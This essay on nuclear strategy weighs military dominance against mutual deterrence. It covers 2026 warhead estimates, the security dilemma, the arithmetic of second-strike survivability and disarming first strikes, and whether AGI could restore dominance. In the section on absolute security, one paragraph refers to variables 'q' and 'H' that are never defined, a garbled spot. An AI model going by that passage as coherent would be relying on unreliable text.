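# Whether military dominance or mutual deterrence secures states in the nuclear and AI eras

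## The question, the basic terms and the present balance of forces

States that fear attack have sought safety in two broad ways. One is to become so strong that no rival can do them serious harm. The other is to accept that rivals can do such harm but ensure that any attacker would suffer just as badly. Strategists have debated these approaches since 1945, mostly in relation to nuclear weapons. The debate has spread to artificial intelligence (AI) because some officials and writers hold that a state must lead in AI to be safe.

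Iran and North Korea show the difference. In 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. China and Russia condemned the American and Israeli attack, as Gulf Today (2026) reported in May. Iran could not destroy an American city in reply, but it could make the war expensive. The fighting pushed up energy prices and slowed the world economy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The United States has not attacked North Korea, a far poorer country with about 60 nuclear warheads, as Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, the annual count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The United States has some sixty times as many warheads available for use, but that advantage is worth much less if even a few of North Korea's could get through American defences.

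The pair is an illustration and proves little by itself. The United States also did not attack North Korea between the 1953 armistice and the first North Korean nuclear test in 2006. During those years, artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China protected the country. The bomb is one of several reasons for American restraint.

### The basic terms

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Warning North Korea never to fire a missile at Seoul is an example. Compellence, a word the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, means using threats to make a rival do something or undo something it has already done. An example would be threatening to bomb North Korea unless it gives up its warheads. Schelling thought compellence was harder because the target has to give way publicly, whereas a deterred government can always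 claim it never meant to attack.

Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Denial means convincing the attacker that the attack will fail. A missile shield is one means of denial, and the Trump administration is planning a very large one, Golden Dome, for which SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. A side that is weaker overall can also use denial. For example, a small island with enough anti-ship missiles may be able to prevent a much larger navy from landing. Punishment means convincing the attacker that retaliation will do it more harm than the attack is worth, even if the attack succeeds. A submarine that would survive an attack on its home country and then fire at the attacker's cities is one means of punishment.

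Nuclear missiles made punishment much easier for weak states. A state that has them can devastate an enemy's cities without first beating its army, and it may not need many. According to Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026), a study based on Chinese-language sources, Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. The damage needed to deter an enemy depends on how much its leaders are willing to bear, so no fixed number of warheads guarantees deterrence.

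A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. The term is narrower than "first use", which would also cover a state firing a single nuclear weapon at an invading army. A disarming first strike leaves the victim nothing to retaliate with. First strikes are a form of counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. Counterforce can also use conventional weapons. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear missions, though Kristensen and Korda add that both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting below the nuclear level.

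A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear forces would survive any first strike to do unacceptable damage in return. States usually rely on submarines at sea for this, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States has about 970 warheads deployed on them. When two rivals both have a secure second strike, each is vulnerable to the other and has strong reason to hold back. This is mutual deterrence, which many writers call mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

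Dominance is military strength so far above every rival's that a state can defeat or disarm them while suffering only losses it can bear. This standard is very hard to meet against a nuclear rival. A larger arsenal is not enough, because the state must be able to prevent a second strike by destroying the rival's weapons before launch or intercepting them in flight. Dominance is still weaker than absolute security, in which no rival could gravely harm the state even if it wanted to.

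Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as able as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. A state that had AGI well before anyone else might learn to find hidden submarines or reliably intercept missiles. It could then regain the dominance over its rivals that their nuclear weapons now prevent.

### From the American monopoly to the end of New START

The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. It kept a large lead through the 1950s and much of the 1960s, but by about 1970 the two countries had reached rough parity in long-range forces. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which tightly limited defences against long-range missiles and so left each country open to the other's retaliation. The United States withdrew in 2002. The world's total of warheads peaked at about 70,300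 in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025), and most of the reduction since then took place in the 1990s. China first tested a bomb in 1964 and kept a small arsenal for half a century. Zhang writes that it had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has since more than doubled that number and built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

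That treaty was New START, which the two countries signed in 2010. DW reported that it limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles, aircraft and submarines. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep observing the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. But the United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Hours later, Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and asked for a new one.

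A week after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*). Mutual caution may therefore keep the limits in place for a time, but neither government is legally bound by them, and outsiders no longer have the official figures that the treaty produced. Serious negotiations had still not begun by September, when *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) criticized the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

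### The arsenals in 2026

Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 are the most recent full set of warhead estimates. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile includes deployed warheads and those in storage that could return to service after some preparation. Retired warheads are due to be dismantled.

| | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Retired | Total |
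|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | none | 620 |
| North Korea | none | 60 | 60 | none | 60 |
| All nine nuclear-armed states | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The American and Russian figures for deployed warheads exceed New START's limit of 1,550 mainly because the estimates include weapons stored at bomber bases, which the treaty counted differently. The American figure also includes about 100 shorter-range bombs in Europe.

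The United States and Russia together hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads, and neither has a lead that would matter much in a war. The United States has about fifty times as many deployed warheads as China, though the estimate of 34 for China is very uncertain. China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either country. Kristensen and Korda's tables add up to about 475 for China, against 400 for the United States and 324 for Russia. However, many of the Chinese launchers are new silos, and estimates of how many hold a missile range from "more than 100", the Pentagon's judgment in 2025, to "hundreds" in SIPRI's announcement of its 2026 yearbook.

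The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. SIPRI points out that this would be only about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile. The forecast also looks high compared with recent growth. The Pentagon's report noted that production slowed in 2024, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, and SIPRI estimates that the stockpile grew by about 20 warheads in 2025. China would have to add between 75 and 95 a year to reach 1,000 in four or five years. In November 2026, Trump said that China would catch up with the United States within ten years, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons 'hot and heavy'*. If he meant the stockpile, that would take about 300 new warheads a year.

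The purpose of China's nuclear build-up bears on the choice between dominance and deterrence. Some American officials and analysts see a bid for parity, or preparation for coercing China's neighbours. Zhang thinks China is belatedly acquiring a secure second strike against the United States. China's force in the 1980s was meant for use against the Soviet Union and had almost no capacity to hit the United States. According to Zhang, Chinese leaders came to regard the United States as their main adversary after 2011, and they worried that American counterforce strikes and missile defences could leave them unable to retaliate.

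Most of the details support Zhang's view. China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, and Kristensen and Korda observe that it has put multiple warheads on fewer of its missiles than it probably could have. Even if China's motive is defensive, the new force could endanger others, because a China that no longer feared a disarming strike might take more risks over Taiwan. Some in Washington already want to deploy more American warheads in response to China's, an example of what scholars call the security dilemma.

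### What the three leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, in the first joint meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. They issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Three of the points concern United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the two sentences that make up the nuclear point, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

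Trump, Xi and Putin set no limit on any arsenal and no date for the dialogue to begin. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they did not mention negotiations on a three-way treaty, which Trump had wanted, and Putin acknowledged afterwards that the goals were not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply. China maintains that the United States and Russia should make substantial cuts before asking it to accept limits. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reported that Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers, but the declaration does not include it. The declaration also does not mention AI, although Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for the technology were a good thing.

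Ronald Reagan used the same sentence about nuclear war in 1984 and repeated it with the Soviet Union at Geneva in 1985 (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France endorsed it in a joint statement in January 2022, which TASS published in full as *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны*. The statement went further than the Shenzhen text and restated the five governments' treaty obligation to negotiate on disarmament. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and China continued to build up its nuclear arsenal.

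Taken literally, the sentence rules out nuclear dominance, since a state that could disarm its rivals with tolerable losses to itself could win. But governments have signed it while paying for missile defences and more accurate weapons, so their signatures are weak evidence that they have permanently accepted mutual vulnerability.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about dominance and deterrence tend to mix three separate questions. Can a state achieve dominance over rivals who have nuclear weapons and are trying to keep them usable? Would dominance make it secure, given that others may take desperate steps to stop it or to catch up? And how safe is mutual deterrence, which has to hold through every crisis and false alarm?

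The answers have to be weighed against each other, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let p be the chance that a bid for dominance succeeds, S the security it brings if it does, F the security a state is left with if the bid fails, and D the security of staying with mutual deterrence. If S is greater than D and D greater than F, the bid makes a state safer on average only if

pS + (1 − p)F > D, or equivalently p > (D − F) / (S − F).

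Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 100 and D is 80. If a failed bid for dominance leaves the state at 75, a chance of success above one in five justifies trying. If failure brings an arms race or a war and leaves the state at 40, the chance must be above two in three. Two people can therefore agree on how likely dominance is and how dangerous deterrence is, but disagree about whether to try because they expect different consequences from failure.

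## Absolute security and the security dilemma

Advocates of dominance sometimes suggest that a strong enough state could achieve absolute security and no longer have to worry about its rivals. Critics reply that no state can do this without frightening all the others, which would make its rivals dangerous.

### What absolute security means

Arnold Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, described security as something a nation can have more or less of, like wealth. He defined it objectively as the absence of threats to what the nation already has, and subjectively as the absence of fear. A nation's fear may not match the threats it faces. After the First World War, France demanded extra guarantees against Germany, and other members of the League of Nations suspected that French fears were exaggerated. In the early 1950s, some weak and exposed countries felt safer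 than the United States did.

Absolute security is the highest degree of objective security. Deterrence and good relations make a state safer by lowering the chance that a rival attacks. Absolute security requires that no rival be able to do the state grave harm, so the chance of attack no longer matters.

Canada had a very low q and a very high H when Wolfers wrote. The United States could have conquered it, but Wolfers thought Canadian leaders probably believed that no opportunity would tempt their neighbour to attack. Canada was secure because of American intentions. In 2025 President Trump repeatedly said that Canada should become the 51st American state. An invasion remained very unlikely, but Canadians had reason to notice that their safety depended on those intentions.

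Dominance is relative strength, and a state can have it without absolute security. In September 2001 the United States was far stronger than Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda had its bases, and nineteen hijackers still killed nearly 3,000 people. A remote island state with good coastal defences and no enemy able to reach it could have absolute security without dominance.

Wolfers thought absolute security was out of the question for most countries unless they could dominate the world. Even then, he expected the fears to move inside the new empire's borders and probably to grow, since the rulers would have former enemies as subjects. He also pointed out that each increase in security requires more taxes and other sacrifices, so a sensible government stops well short of the maximum.

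### Why one state's security can be another's danger

Henry Kissinger argued in *A World Restored* (1957), a study of European diplomacy after Napoleon, that absolute security for one power means absolute insecurity for all the others. John Herz had already named the mechanism the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no authority above them gather power to protect themselves, which makes their neighbours less secure and leads those neighbours to gather power too. The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time and, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), did not think leaders could overcome the dilemma. Robert Jervis was more hopeful, and in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) he worked out when the dilemma is strong and when it is weak.

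Together their writings support the following argument:

1. No world government protects states or makes them keep their promises.
2. A state cannot be sure what its rivals will want in future, so it has to plan around what they could do.
3. A state is absolutely secure only if no rival can do it grave harm.
4. The forces that would take away a rival's ability to do harm would also let their owner attack that rival.
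5. A rival of an absolutely secure state could therefore neither defend itself nor retaliate, and would depend on that state's goodwill.
6. Rivals will try to prevent this by arming, finding allies or striking while they still can.

A state seeking absolute security therefore threatens all its rivals and, unless it conquers them, may end up less safe than when it began.

Kissinger's evidence came largely from peace settlements. In 1815 the victors at the Congress of Vienna made a peace that all the great powers could accept, and by his reckoning it lasted almost exactly a century. In 1919 the victors tried to keep Germany too weak to fight, and twenty years later it was at war with them again. In 1945 the Allies went much further, occupying and dividing Germany, and it has not attacked anyone since. This fits Kissinger's remark that only conquest can bring absolute security, but it also shows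 that a crushing victory can lead to a lasting peace. The western Allies then helped rebuild West Germany and took it into their alliance, so the case does not show what crushing an enemy achieves by itself.

Premise 4, about forces that can both protect and attack, is the most open to doubt. A mountain range protects a country without threatening anyone. Jervis therefore distinguished passive invulnerability, which a state cannot use to threaten others, from invulnerability that comes from being stronger than they are. This second kind gives a state a safe base from which to exploit its neighbours.

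States often mistake one kind for the other. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring British troops nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right. Germany's navy was aimed at Britain, but Britain's navy could seize German colonies and stop German trade whenever the two countries quarrelled.

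The dilemma can trap even two states that would both prefer peace. Jervis used the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. Suppose each of two states must decide whether to build a new weapon. Each likes it best if neither builds (worth 4), next best if it alone builds (3), then if both build (2), and least if only the other builds (1). If r is the chance that the other holds back, holding back is the better choice when

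4r + 1(1 − r) > 3r + 2(1 − r), or r > 1/2.

The order of preferences is Jervis's, and the numbers are invented. If being the only state without the weapon would mean destruction, worth −8 instead of 1, a state will hold back only if r, the probability that its rival also holds back, exceeds 10/11. If it would be only slightly worse than both building, worth 1.8, r need only exceed 1/6. A state that could survive being wrong about its rival therefore needs less confidence to hold back. A bid for absolute security makes a rival's worst outcome much worse, so the rival must be nearly certain of the other side's intentions before it will hold back.

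### Jervis's four worlds

The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a state can defend itself with forces that look different from those an aggressor would buy. Jervis combined these two factors into four possible worlds.

| | Attack and defence look alike | Attack and defence look different |
|---|---|---|
| Attack is easier | Peaceful states must arm like aggressors, and whoever strikes first gains. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it. | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may pay. Hypothetical example: both sides rely on submarines that the other can find and sink. |
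| Defence is easier | Arms alarm neighbours, but moderate states can all be fairly safe. Example: most of history, when fortresses worked alongside armies that could also attack. | States can protect themselves without threatening anyone, and aggressors give themselves away. Example: both sides rely on submarines that neither can find. |

Jervis could find no past case of the world in which attack is easier than defence but looks different from it. He placed Europe before 1914 in the most dangerous world because its leaders believed that the attacker had a great advantage, so each hurried to mobilize. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured the defender, and Jervis argued that Europe could have been in the safest world if its leaders had understood this. Mistaken beliefs about technology can therefore lead to war even when the technology itself gives no one a reason to attack.

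Governments can sometimes make themselves safer by limiting their ability to attack each other. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could still have taken the Philippines but would have struggled to go further, and an American fleet crossing the ocean without strong bases would have been vulnerable near Japan. For about a decade each country had a navy better suited to defence than to attack. The arrangement depended on Japan being content with the territory it had, and by 1941 it wanted Malaya and the Dutch East Indies.

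Sebastian Rosato argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the dilemma, whatever weapons they have, and that it almost always makes them compete. The collapse of the naval agreements fits his view, but if weapons and geography make no difference, it is hard to explain the decade before the collapse. Jervis also thought that nuclear forces able to survive an attack have much the same effect as a defensive advantage, because they make attack pointless.

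### Objections to the argument

John Mearsheimer accepts that states have no protector and cannot be sure of their rivals' intentions, but in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) he draws the opposite lesson from Kissinger's. He argues that the strongest state is the safest. A state that cannot know who will threaten it in twenty years cannot know how much power will be enough, so it should take more whenever it can do so without sacrificing too much. Mearsheimer thinks that oceans make it nearly impossible to dominate the world, and that the best a great power can realistically hope for is to dominate its own region and keep other states from dominating theirs.

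This reasoning is a good argument against relying on restraint alone for safety, but most states that tried to dominate their regions failed. Mearsheimer counts the United States as the only modern state to have succeeded. Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all tried, and each was defeated and at least partly occupied. One success in five would justify the attempt only if failure did little harm. However, Napoleon and Hitler wanted much more than safety, so a more cautious state might face less danger than their defeats suggest.

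Randall Schweller's *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996) argues that if all states wanted only to be safe, they would have little reason to fear one another, so some must be greedy, meaning willing to take what belongs to others even when nobody threatens them. Premise 6 treats a rival's resistance as a product of fear, but a greedy state would also object to a neighbour's absolute security, because it could no longer bully that neighbour. Reassuring such a state is useless and may be disastrous. Jervis also saw this danger, writing that British leaders took Hitler for a man with limited grievances and so followed a policy that helped to destroy Europe.

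Schweller's point weakens the argument but does not refute it. A state facing several rivals will rarely know which are greedy, and a state can be both greedy and afraid. A contented government may also be replaced by an ambitious one. Wolfers recommended building enough strength to resist an attack and giving the other side fewer reasons to attack. Building enough strength to make every rival helpless goes beyond his advice and alarms fearful states as much as greedy ones.

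William Wohlforth challenged the expectation that rivals will resist a dominant state. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), he argued that an overwhelming lead ends the rivalry that a small one invites, and that the American lead after the Soviet collapse was too large for others to contest. A challenger would have to spend enormous sums for decades, and its neighbours would become alarmed long before it caught up. The American lead would also give the other major powers less reason to arm against one another.

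Davide Fiammenghi's *A Neorealist Synthesis* proposes a way to reconcile these positions. More power makes a weak state safer, but past a certain point it makes a strong state less safe, because allies drift away and opponents combine. If the state becomes too strong to oppose, the others give in and its security rises again. The middle stage matters most for a bid for dominance, because a state that stops there faces alarmed rivals that can still oppose it.

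### The United States as a test

The United States has come closer to absolute security than any other great power. Wolfers noted that for a long time no probable enemy could reach it, and that neglecting its defences did it no harm. In *America Invulnerable* (1988) James Chace and Caleb Carr traced an American quest for absolute security from the War of 1812, when British troops burned Washington, to Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles.

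Much of this safety had little to do with military strength. In the 1880s, the United States had an army of fewer than 30,000 men and a navy weaker than several in Europe. The oceans protected the country, and Canada and Mexico were too weak to threaten it. The case is therefore poor evidence that military strength could make a state without two oceans as safe.

The neighbours' experience supports premise 5, that a rival of such a state depends on its goodwill. Mexico lost about half its territory to the United States in the 1840s. American troops occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934 and intervened repeatedly in Cuba, Nicaragua and elsewhere. Most of these countries could do nothing to stop it, which counts in favour of Wohlforth. Cuba was the exception. After the United States sponsored an invasion by Cuban exiles in 1961, Fidel Castro let the Soviet Union place nuclear missiles on the island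 in 1962. Castro had his own revolutionary aims and Nikita Khrushchev had Soviet ones, but fear of another invasion also contributed to the decision. American dominance over a small neighbour had therefore helped to bring Soviet missiles within 150 kilometres of Florida, a much larger danger than Cuba alone had posed.

The American pursuit of absolute security also had no natural end. Wolfers observed that states acquire bases and buffer zones to protect what they have and then need to protect those too. Jervis recounts the same complaint from the British prime minister Arthur Balfour, who found that every few years the gateways the army said it must guard to defend India had moved further away.

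After 1991 the United States had no equal in conventional forces. It never had absolute security, because Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads, but its lead was close to the one Wohlforth described. For more than a decade no great power seriously tried to match it, and no two great powers went to war. This record supports Wohlforth's argument, but the American lead was not the only cause of the peace. Nuclear weapons had also helped keep the great powers from fighting during the Cold War, when there were two superpowers.

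Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) looked at smaller countries and found much less peace. The United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended, against Iraq twice, Serbia over Kosovo, and Afghanistan. Monteiro argued that the unequal distribution of power led to these wars. During the Cold War, a small state in conflict with one superpower could often turn to the other. Once only one remained, the small state had to give in or find its own deterrent, and nuclear weapons were the most effective one. This gave the United States a reason to attack before the state acquired them.

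The contrast between Iran and North Korea fits Monteiro's argument, and so does the fate of Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011. Monteiro may still have overstated the role of unipolarity, since North Korea began its nuclear work during the Cold War and American leaders could have stayed out of at least the 2003 Iraq war.

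Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger warned in *Dr. Henry A. Kissinger Reflects on Working Toward Peace* that other countries would gradually oppose an American attitude they saw as hegemonic. *Reviewing politics* (New Statesman, 2009) reported that the US National Intelligence Council predicted American dominance would end by 2025. That date was about right for China's region, where the United States can no longer count on an easy victory, but too early for most of the rest of the world. The American lead that Wohlforth described did postpone rivalry among the great powers, but for decades at most.

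### How China and Russia use the phrase

Chinese and Russian officials now make Kissinger's argument against the United States. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office accused "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority". The country is plainly the United States, since the same document describes the American Golden Dome missile defence as a "pursuit of absolute security" that threatens others. Vladimir Putin had already written in a February 2012 article, *Russia and the Changing World*, that Americans were obsessed with becoming invulnerable, and that one nation's invulnerability would leave every other nation vulnerable.

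If the missile shield worked well enough to block retaliation, the United States could attack safely, even though Americans describe the shield as purely defensive. But China and Russia do not apply the same reasoning to themselves.

China's government maintains that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires and never joins an arms race. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"* identifies the white paper as China's first statement of nuclear policy since its rapid nuclear expansion became public. Robert Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, warned that it might disappoint readers hoping for more openness about the arsenal. China is also developing missile defences, which it describes as solely for self-defence and aimed at nobody, but it rejects the same assurance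 from the United States.

Jervis found the same blind spot in the American debate over NATO. In 1949 the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that only a country planning aggression could have reason to fear the alliance. The Chinese government likewise writes that a stronger Chinese military always strengthens the forces of peace. Officials who believe their own side's strength serves peace will tend to read a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions.

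The Chinese build-up is still far from a bid for absolute security against the United States, which has about six times as many usable warheads. China's neighbour Japan, however, has no nuclear weapons and relies on American protection. China's government wants the United States to stop deploying medium-range missiles in the region and opposes its promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons. If the United States agreed, China would be safer but Japan would be more exposed.

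Russia's complaint is harder to reconcile with the size of its nuclear arsenal. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, as an answer to American missile defences, although Russia already had thousands of warheads, far more than any existing defence could stop. In December 2021 his government demanded that NATO never admit Ukraine and that it remove forces from eastern Europe, and two months later Russia invaded Ukraine.

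Fear of NATO may have been one motive, but Putin had also written in 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which suggests he wanted territory and control that no security guarantee would have given him. Whatever the motives, Russia's neighbours responded as Herz would have expected. Finland and Sweden gave up their long-standing policies of military non-alignment, and Finland's entry into NATO in 2023 more than doubled Russia's land border with the alliance.

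## The secure second strike and how mutual deterrence works

Jervis's comparison of nuclear forces to a strong defence fails if an attacker can destroy those forces first. American strategists saw this early but took more than a decade to work out how hard nuclear forces are to protect.

### From having the bomb to being able to strike back

Bernard Brodie, a naval strategist at Yale, edited *The Absolute Weapon* in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. He wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and would now be to avert them. He reasoned that if 2,000 bombs were enough to ruin either side's economy, a side with 6,000 would have little advantage over one with 2,000. But a country first had to guarantee that it could retaliate after an attack, a condition that many later writers took for granted.

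The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that aggression would still be folly if the Soviet Union had 10,000 missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, thought this was badly wrong. Wohlstetter (1958) quoted Rovere's claim in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which *Foreign Affairs* published the following January. He calculated that even if the ten bombers stood at separate bases in very strong shelters, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving an attack on that scale.

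He argued that to deter, a force must be able to strike second, which means meeting six requirements. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences and destroy its targets even if they are sheltered. The probabilities of meeting each requirement multiply, so a bomber with an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the last five would have only about a one in three chance of succeeding.

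Buying more bombers was a poor remedy. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a Soviet missile costing $16 million might destroy it on the ground. Wohlstetter put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better, even allowing for missiles that failed or missed. He overestimated the immediate danger, since the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles ready in 1960. But his distinction between the weapons a state owns and the weapons that would survive an attack does not depend on how immediate the danger was.

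In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling pointed out that the United States could have killed most of Japan's population in 1945 without nuclear weapons, but only because Japan was by then defenceless. In earlier wars the loser could rarely do the same to the winner. Surviving nuclear missiles matter so much, he explained, because they allow a country that is losing, or has already lost, to destroy the victor's cities. He also warned that deadly weapons that cannot survive an attack give the advantage to whoever shoots first, just as two gunfighters can each kill the other but usually only the slower one dies.

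### How the weapons survive

Missile submarines survive by hiding. Nuclear power lets them stay submerged for months, and an attacker would have to find every one on patrol at about the same time. The United States deploys about 970 warheads on its 14 submarines, or about 70 a boat, so missing just one would be disastrous for the attacker. In port, however, a submarine is a large, stationary target that one warhead can destroy. Submerged submarines are also hard to reach by radio, because most signals do not travel far through seawater.

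Mobile launchers, which are usually heavy trucks, survive by moving. Suppose an attacker sees a truck that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, and the attacker's missile takes half an hour to arrive. By then the truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any truck within five kilometres, the attacker needs at least 16 warheads to cover the area. Roads and terrain narrow the search, and continuous tracking would narrow it much further. Launchers also have to be out of their garrisons to survive this way. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* reports that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so these forces depend on a timely order to disperse.

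Silos cannot be hidden, but their concrete and steel can withstand anything except a very close explosion. Attacking them also takes many warheads. An attacker that aims two warheads at each of the 400 American silo missiles, most or all of which carry one warhead, uses 800 warheads to destroy about 400. A government can also launch its silo missiles before the enemy's warheads land, but it would then be relying on its warning system to be right.

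Bombers are very easy to destroy on the ground, so they survive by taking off within minutes of a warning or by already being in the air. Unlike missiles, they can turn back. Keeping them airborne is expensive. Many Americans in the 1950s believed that a third of the bomber force was always in the air, armed and ready, but Wohlstetter found that in 1956 the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time.

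States that can afford it mix these forces, because an attack that works against one may be useless against another. A more accurate missile, for example, is a greater threat to silos but no more useful against a submarine on patrol.

### The arithmetic of a disarming first strike

Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 targets and has a chance s of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is s¹⁰⁰.

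| Chance of destroying each target | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

An attacker that succeeds 99 times in 100 is therefore more likely than not to face retaliation. Extra warheads improve the attacker's odds against silos, but not against a submarine whose location is unknown. If one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, four have a 99.84 per cent chance if they fail independently. Four warheads for each of 100 silos would then destroy them all about 85 per cent of the time.

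Independence is a generous assumption for the defender. Suppose all 100 weapons need an order that passes through one command network, and the attacker has a chance c of silencing it. The chance of escaping retaliation becomes

c + (1 − c)s¹⁰⁰.

With s at 95 per cent and c at 40 per cent, the chance rises from 0.6 per cent to about 40 per cent. Shared technical flaws have a similar effect. If an attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each of six submarines, it will find them all less than 2 per cent of the time. But if a single new sensor would reveal all six, and has a 50 per cent chance of working against that class of submarine, the attacker will find them all half the time.

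States have tried to prepare for the loss of command. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead. Disabling a command network may also give an attacker only a little time. The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that weapons cut off from command would still exist, so the attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government before communications returned.

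A shared weakness, such as a leak or a software error, might also spoil the attack on all 100 targets at once. Fearon's main point is that nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so a leader whose generals promise 99.9 per cent has no good way to check the figure. He expects this to remain true even for a state with AGI.

Wohlstetter thought such uncertainty was weak protection. The attacker can watch the defender for years and strike when its forces are least ready, and the defender's doubts about the attacker's missiles do not restrain the attacker. He also observed that a government facing disastrous defeat or the collapse of its empire might consider a risky first strike the smaller danger. Fearon's point about rehearsal applies to the attacker's own doubts. It is persuasive for a leader who could leave things as they are, but less so for one who expects to lose everything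 anyway and therefore has less reason to insist on 99.9 per cent.

### The nuclear revolution

Jervis, Kenneth Waltz and Charles Glaser were the leading advocates of the view that secure second strikes have changed international politics fundamentally. Jervis called this change the nuclear revolution in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). The theory rests on three premises, each with its own conclusion:

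1. Each side could devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. Neither can therefore win an all-out war in any useful sense.
2. A small number of surviving warheads would do more harm than any conquest is worth. A state therefore does not need to match its rival's arsenal.
3. A state usually cares more about keeping what it has than its rival cares about taking it. The defender will therefore run greater risks, and the status quo is easier to defend.

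If this is right, the security dilemma should largely disappear among states with secure second strikes. A rival's larger arsenal would no longer threaten a state's survival, so neither side would have much reason to race to build more weapons.

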